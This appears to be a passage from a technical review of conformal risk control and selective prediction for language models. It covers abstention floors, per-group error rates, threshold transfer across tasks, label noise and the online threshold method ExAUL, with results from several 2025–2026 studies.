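The overall wrong-answer rate and the selective error rate are closer when a model is right more often. The newer but smaller Qwen3.5-4B, after the same training, answered 47.9% of DAPO problems correctly and 5.0% wrongly at the 4,000-token limit. This wrong-answer rate was within the error limit, so the cutoff withheld no answers, and about 9% of the answers given were wrong.

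Chen and Li also tried to certify the selective error rate itself. They tested ten fixed cutoffs with binomial tests and a Bonferroni correction, which allows a 10% chance of approving an unsafe cutoff. They made 72 attempts per collection, covering nine trained or untrained models, two token limits and four limits on the selective error rate. The table shows how many of the 18 attempts at each error limit produced a certificate.

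| Limit on the selective error rate | DAPO | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 15% | 12 | 0 |
| 20% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 18 | 3 |

The DAPO results are less secure because the researchers ran that analysis on data they had already seen. The three Omni-MATH certificates all allow nearly a third of the answers to be wrong. A rough calculation shows why there are so few certificates. If Tail-CRC accepts answers to 22.5% of 300 calibration problems, it accepts about 68. Certifying a 30% error limit requires that at most 11 of these be wrong, but at a 26% error rate we would expect about 18 wrong answers.

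### Where simpler methods did as well

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original Qwen3-8B did about as well as Tail-CRC when left to finish on its own. On Omni-MATH, it gave almost as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. On DAPO, it gave fewer right answers, but only 2% of its answers were wrong. Finishing within the limit seems to be a useful sign of confidence by itself, probably because models tend to finish sooner on problems they can solve. That sign is lost when every response is forced to end.

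The training also helped little on Omni-MATH once every system had its own cutoff. At 4,000 tokens, Tail-CRC's score, counted as right answers minus wrong ones, was only 0.2 points higher than that of the untrained, forced model with the same kind of cutoff. Training had added 6.6 points of right answers but 11.6 points of wrong ones, so a good filter should reject most of the additional answers.

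The case against penalties is also weaker when each version has its own cutoff. At 4,000 tokens, the version trained on correctness alone still had the best balance of right and wrong answers, but on Omni-MATH its lead over two of the three penalty variants could be due to chance. At 8,000 tokens on Omni-MATH, the version trained with a penalty of 1 kept 4 points more right answers than Tail-CRC.

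A better score can help if the operator has full access to the model. Chen and Li replaced each token's surprise with the entropy of the model's probability distribution at that point, which doesn't depend on which token the model picked. This clearly improved the ranking in 7 of 36 comparisons, all on DAPO. At 8,000 tokens on DAPO, it raised Qwen3-8B's right answers from 39.1% to 43.7% and its wrong answers from 5.9% to 6.2%.

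Tail-CRC is most useful when tokens are scarce or the model rarely finishes by itself. The trained Qwen3-8B generated answers at 4,000 tokens 2.2 times as fast as the original model did at 8,000. Qwen3.5-4B left 93% of DAPO problems unfinished at 8,000 tokens and answered 7.0% correctly. With training and forcing, it answered 47.9% correctly at 4,000 tokens.

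## When does the guarantee fail or leave almost nothing answered?

A model that is wrong more often than the error limit allows must abstain on a minimum share of cases, whatever method sets the threshold. With real confidence scores, it usually has to abstain on far more. Even a valid guarantee can mislead, because it limits only the average error rate on cases like those in the calibration set, and an error means only a disagreement with that set's labels. The best remedy is usually to calibrate on a fresh set of carefully labelled cases from the setting where the system will run.

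### The least a model can abstain on

Suppose a model would get 24 of 100 cases wrong, and the user accepts a selective error rate of 10%. With a perfect confidence score, the model could answer all 76 cases that it gets right. It could also answer about 8.4 cases wrong, which is 10% of the 84.4 it would answer in total. It would have to abstain on the other 15.6.

More generally, let $\mu$ be the error rate without abstention and $A$ the share of cases on which the model abstains. At most a share $\alpha$ of the given answers may be wrong. The abstentions remove the most errors if the model would have got every one of those cases wrong. Therefore:

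$$\mu \le \alpha(1-A) + A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends computing this floor before setting any threshold. The example uses its figures for Qwen2.5-72B, which had an average error of 24% when it extracted names of people, places and organisations from news stories (the CoNLL dataset). The 3-billion-parameter version had an average error of 42%, so it would have to abstain on at least 35.6% of cases. If the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all cases, including abstentions, the floor drops to $\mu - \alpha$, or 14% in the example.

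A model can reach the floor only if its score ranks wrong answers below right ones. Suppose the score only splits the cases into a more confident half with a 14% error rate and a less confident half with a 34% error rate. The average is still 24%, but no threshold brings the error rate below 14%, so under a 10% limit the model must abstain on everything.

Kotte describes another gap for outputs that can be partly right. If errors range evenly from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.25, the floor on the abstention rate is 33%, but even a perfect ranking must abstain on 50%. This gap doesn't arise when answers are either right or wrong. Any safety margin for sampling error, such as the binomial bound's, adds abstentions.

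The next table compares the floor with actual abstention for some of Kotte's models, using the best of several confidence scores.

| | Error without abstention | Limit | Floor | Actual abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 34% | 10% | 27% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 34% | 15% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 34% | 20% | 18% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 55% | 20% | 44% | 64% |
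| Qwen2.5-14B, CoNLL | 26% | 20% | 8% | 97% |

These figures seem to predate a correction to the threshold search, so they are only a rough guide. The gap is probably larger on CoNLL because the scores ranked answers less well there. The best score, agreement among samples, had an average AUROC of 0.71 on CoNLL and 0.82 on TriviaQA. In the corrected experiments, Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. The most successful of three methods approved a threshold in only 80, mostly on a data-extraction task where the models made few errors.

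Judges can also abstain far more often than the floor requires. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on about 27% of MT-Bench pairs, so its abstention floor at a 10% error limit is 19%, but with SCOPE it abstained on 75%.

If the floor is too high, the user needs a more accurate model or a looser limit. If the floor is low but the model still abstains on most cases, a better score can help, as it did when Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to predict its own errors. Kotte found that combining several existing scores raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and never produced an approved threshold where each score had failed on its own.

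### An average can hide a high error rate on hard questions

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 to easy questions and 20 to hard ones. If 5% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones are wrong, the selective error rate is 10%. A user who asks only hard questions still gets a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the share of answers to hard questions grows to half, the overall rate rises to 17.5%.

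In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's own confidence and set one threshold for all three groups to limit the error rate to 10%. The worst group's error rate was above 10% in 70 to 96% of random trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions.

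They then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half without changing the threshold. The overall error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. With a separate threshold for each group, these rates fell to 0%, 0% and 11%. Sorting questions by the model's own confidence partly builds in this result, so the researchers also sorted them by a different model's confidence. The single threshold still failed in 31 to 39% of trials, compared with 2 to 7% for the separate thresholds.

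Their full method, HG-CRC, arranges the groups in a tree, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. It sets a threshold for each group with the binomial bound, using a Bonferroni correction so that all the limits should hold at once. It first checks a new question against the threshold for its narrowest group. If the question doesn't pass, the method tries the threshold for the next wider group, which it sets using only the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered.

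| Single threshold → HG-CRC | Coverage | Average error rate | Trials above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 47.8% | 7.0% → 1.8% | 11.0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% → 47.5% | 6.7% → 2.0% | 9.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 3.0% |

The single threshold should have failed in at most 5% of trials. It probably failed more often because the researchers kept the most permissive of 100 thresholds that passed, without correcting for the search. HG-CRC does the same within each group, so its proof has the same gap.

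Much of HG-CRC's safety comes from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until its coverage matched HG-CRC's, and in five of six comparisons the single threshold protected the worst group about as well. When difficulty is defined by the model's own confidence, a single threshold at 48% coverage protects the hard third by answering none of it. The case for a separate threshold per group is stronger when the groups are subjects or languages, because a model may be overconfident in one group and not in another.

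Separate thresholds for each group need many labels, however. With a 10% error limit and five groups, each threshold needs at least 44 accepted cases to pass, even with no errors, compared with 29 for a single group. With 171 groups (57 subjects at three levels of difficulty), each would need 78. It seems best to choose a few important groups in advance, set a threshold for each, and report both coverage and error rates by group, since a group can meet the limit only because the system rarely answers its questions.

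### Moving to a new task or prompt

Changing the prompt can make a threshold unsafe. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3% on ARC Challenge. A new threshold, set on examples with the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

An old threshold can also be needlessly strict. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 29% of ARC questions with a threshold from the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro. When the threshold was set on ARC, it answered 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. With 25 labels it answered nothing, because no threshold can pass with so few.

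Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another with an error limit of 10%. In 14 of 16 runs, the error rate among the questions the model answered exceeded the limit, and in the other two the model answered almost nothing. The models' error rates on the new datasets were 40 to 84%, so they would have had to abstain on at least a third of cases even if their scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Almost no threshold had passed at 10% on the original datasets either, so the change of data can't explain all the failures. Smaller changes can be harmless. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the old thresholds still worked on average after three months of changes in search results.

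A user might instead keep the threshold and move a correction to the judge's confidence from one task to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including maths, code and summaries. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another. One of the corrections was Platt scaling, which turns confidence $c$ into $c'$ with a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

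$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with no shift and a slope of $1/T$. The table shows results for the eight main judges, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters, over 448 transfers.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, from another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, from another task | 0.267 | 13% |
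| Temperature scaling, from all other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, from 16 labels on the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

A judge that always stated 50% would score 0.25, so even after the best correction these judges were barely more informative than a coin flip. Temperature scaling may have been safer mainly because a high temperature moves every confidence towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge in the study, started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount and did not worsen it in any transfer.

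In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the difference in accuracy between two tasks did not reliably predict the harm from transferring Platt scaling between them. The correlation was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

They also show that the gap can be zero even when a judge's confidence is badly wrong on a new task. Suppose a judge states 25% confidence in half of the answers and 75% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. In a new task, the 25% answers might be right 75% of the time and the 75% answers 25% of the time. Half of all answers are right in each task, so the gap is zero. A formal test based on the gap detected only 13% of seriously miscalibrated transfers, even with 1,024 labels from each task.

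Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, keep the answers in the same order, so they make no difference to a user who sets a new threshold on labelled cases from the new task. Sixteen labels are enough for a rough correction but not for a strict guarantee, because even if a model answered all 16 cases correctly, the binomial bound on its error rate would still be about 17%.

### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

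Semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among a model's repeated answers, can't detect an error that the model makes every time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such errors when Qwen3-4B answered TriviaQA questions. A large cluster of answers had near-zero entropy and included both right and wrong ones.

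A threshold can't separate answers that have the same score. If 15% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, even the strictest entropy threshold has a selective error rate of 15%. A guarantee from the binomial bound would still hold, but with a limit of 10%, there would usually be too many errors at every threshold, so the method would abstain on everything. Phillips and colleagues used the naive rule instead. When they tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions from BioASQ, the actual error rate stayed well above the strictest targets.

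They address this with a small classifier that combines entropy with the prediction of a probe, which reads the model's hidden state just before it answers. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.844 with entropy alone, 0.888 with the probe alone and 0.910 with both.

Results elsewhere were less consistent. Phillips and colleagues report broad improvements, but mostly over entropy scores that take less compute. The combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 5 of 12 pairs of model and dataset. It raised AUROC for Qwen3-4B on all three datasets but lowered it for Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral 8B on all three. One likely reason is that the classifier learned from the probe's predictions on questions the probe had been trained on. Those predictions look better than they would on new questions, so the classifier probably gave the probe too much weight.

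The researchers also measured the gap between the actual error rate and targets from 5% to 30%. Adding the probe cut the average gap from 21.5 to 5.7 points for Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, but raised it from 19.7 to 38.9 points for Qwen3-4B on BioASQ. The 38.9-point figure is misleading because the measure treats complete abstention as if the model had answered every question. Qwen3-4B got 60% of the BioASQ questions wrong, so abstaining on all of them at every target would count as an average gap of about 42 points. With the combined score, the model probably abstained on every question at most targets.

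A probe still seems worth adding for models that often repeat their errors. The classifier should be trained on predictions for questions that the probe was not trained on, and the threshold should then be chosen using a separate set of labelled examples.

### Errors and disagreements in the labels

The guarantee limits how often the system's answers disagree with the labels, so its value depends on how good the labels are. Random errors in them mostly cost coverage. Salem and colleagues flipped some of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B at random and set a single threshold with a 10% limit:

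| Labels flipped | Coverage | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

If the true error rate is $r$ and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, the measured error rate is $r + \eta(1-2r)$. With 10% of labels flipped, even perfect answers appear wrong 10% of the time, so hardly any threshold can pass.

Labelling errors that favour the model are more dangerous, and the experiment did not test them. If the labels count half of the wrong answers as right, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%. This can happen when the model that writes the labels makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

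Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, used GPT-5.4-nano to mark answers as right or wrong. The model agreed with human labels on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. If it disagrees as often on the answers a system chooses to give, a 10% error rate by its labels could be as high as 18.3% by human labels.

For preferences, disagreement among annotators matters too. Suppose 90% of a judge's verdicts match the majority of annotators, and on average 90% of annotators side with the majority. If the two are unrelated, a verdict matches a randomly chosen annotator about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

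The best reply is to have people check the labels of the accepted cases. With a fixed threshold, the binomial bound uses only those cases, so the abstentions don't need careful labels. If the threshold passes with the checked labels, the guarantee covers agreement with people.

### Learning the threshold from users' feedback

A threshold set once assumes that later cases resemble the calibration set. The method that Lee and colleagues propose, ExAUL, drops this assumption and keeps adjusting the threshold while the system runs. It learns from a thumbs up or down on each answer it gives, and never finds out whether the answers it withheld were right. For each question:

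1. ExAUL picks one of 1,000 thresholds at random, favouring those that have done well so far.
2. It answers if the model's confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains.
3. If it answers, the user marks the answer as right or wrong.
4. It updates the weight of every threshold whose result it can now work out.

One piece of feedback gives ExAUL information about many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.7 gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let the same error through, so ExAUL lowers the weight of all of them. An abstention is also informative about many thresholds, because every threshold above the model's confidence would have abstained too. Without these inferences, the bound on ExAUL's losses would be about 30 times as large.

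The penalties are roughly 1 for a wrong answer, $\alpha$ for abstaining and 0 for a right answer, as in Chow's rule. Suppose ExAUL gives $N$ answers to $T$ questions and $W$ of them are wrong. Its total penalty is $W + \alpha(T-N)$, while a threshold so high that it never answers would get $\alpha T$. If ExAUL does at most $R$ worse than the best fixed threshold, then:

$$W + \alpha(T-N) \le \alpha T + R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{W}{N} \le \alpha + \frac{R}{N}$$

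With high probability, $R$ grows only with the square root of $T$, so the excess error rate shrinks over time if the system keeps answering a steady share of questions. The exact bound has a small extra term because ExAUL is also penalized slightly for abstaining too much. The bound holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent who sees all of ExAUL's past decisions, as long as the opponent can't see which threshold ExAUL will pick next.

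The formal bound is loose. With 30,000 questions, half of them answered, and 95% confidence, it allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 14 percentage points, so a 10% target guarantees only an error rate of at most about 24%. Guaranteeing an excess of at most one point would take about 1.7 million questions, even if the system answered all of them.

ExAUL did much better than this in practice, but it could still exceed the target. In streams of 60,000 questions with a target of 10%, GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and the rest from the easier TriviaQA, and 13.8% when four fifths came from Natural Questions. Across mixes and models, error rates were about 16 to 21% on Natural Questions and 5 to 7% on TriviaQA, so the average over the stream again hid a large difference between groups.

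Lee and colleagues also used a language model as an opponent that chose questions to cause errors. ExAUL kept the error rate below a 20% target over 15,000 questions. The opponent began by asking only hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain more often. An opponent may therefore be unable to push the long-run error rate far above the target, but can still make the system much less useful.

A threshold that is set once protects users starting with the first answer, provided the data don't change. ExAUL needs no labelled examples to start, but it learns from errors that its early users receive. No method that ever answers can guarantee an error rate below the limit at every moment because, as Kotte points out, an opponent can make the first answer wrong, which puts the error rate so far at 100%.

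Kotte attributes the failure to missing feedback on withheld answers, and proposes a monitor that receives the outcome of every case. The monitor stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers between datasets. But the same opponent would defeat it, because the monitor also has to answer before it receives the outcome. Its proof covers the average over all past cases above a threshold, including cases from before the monitor started to answer.

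Kotte also tested adaptive conformal inference, an earlier online method, which exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. This is weak evidence against the method, because the update rule in the paper appears to be backwards. An error lowers the threshold, so the system answers more. In 13 of the runs, the system abstained on either at most 10% or at least 75% of cases, as expected if the threshold kept moving in one direction.

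For most systems, it seems safer to start with a threshold set on labelled data, have people regularly label a random sample of the answers the system gives, and reset the threshold when the error rate rises. User feedback can help, but users often can't tell that an answer is wrong. In ExAUL's tests on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the feedback came from a model that could see the correct answer.
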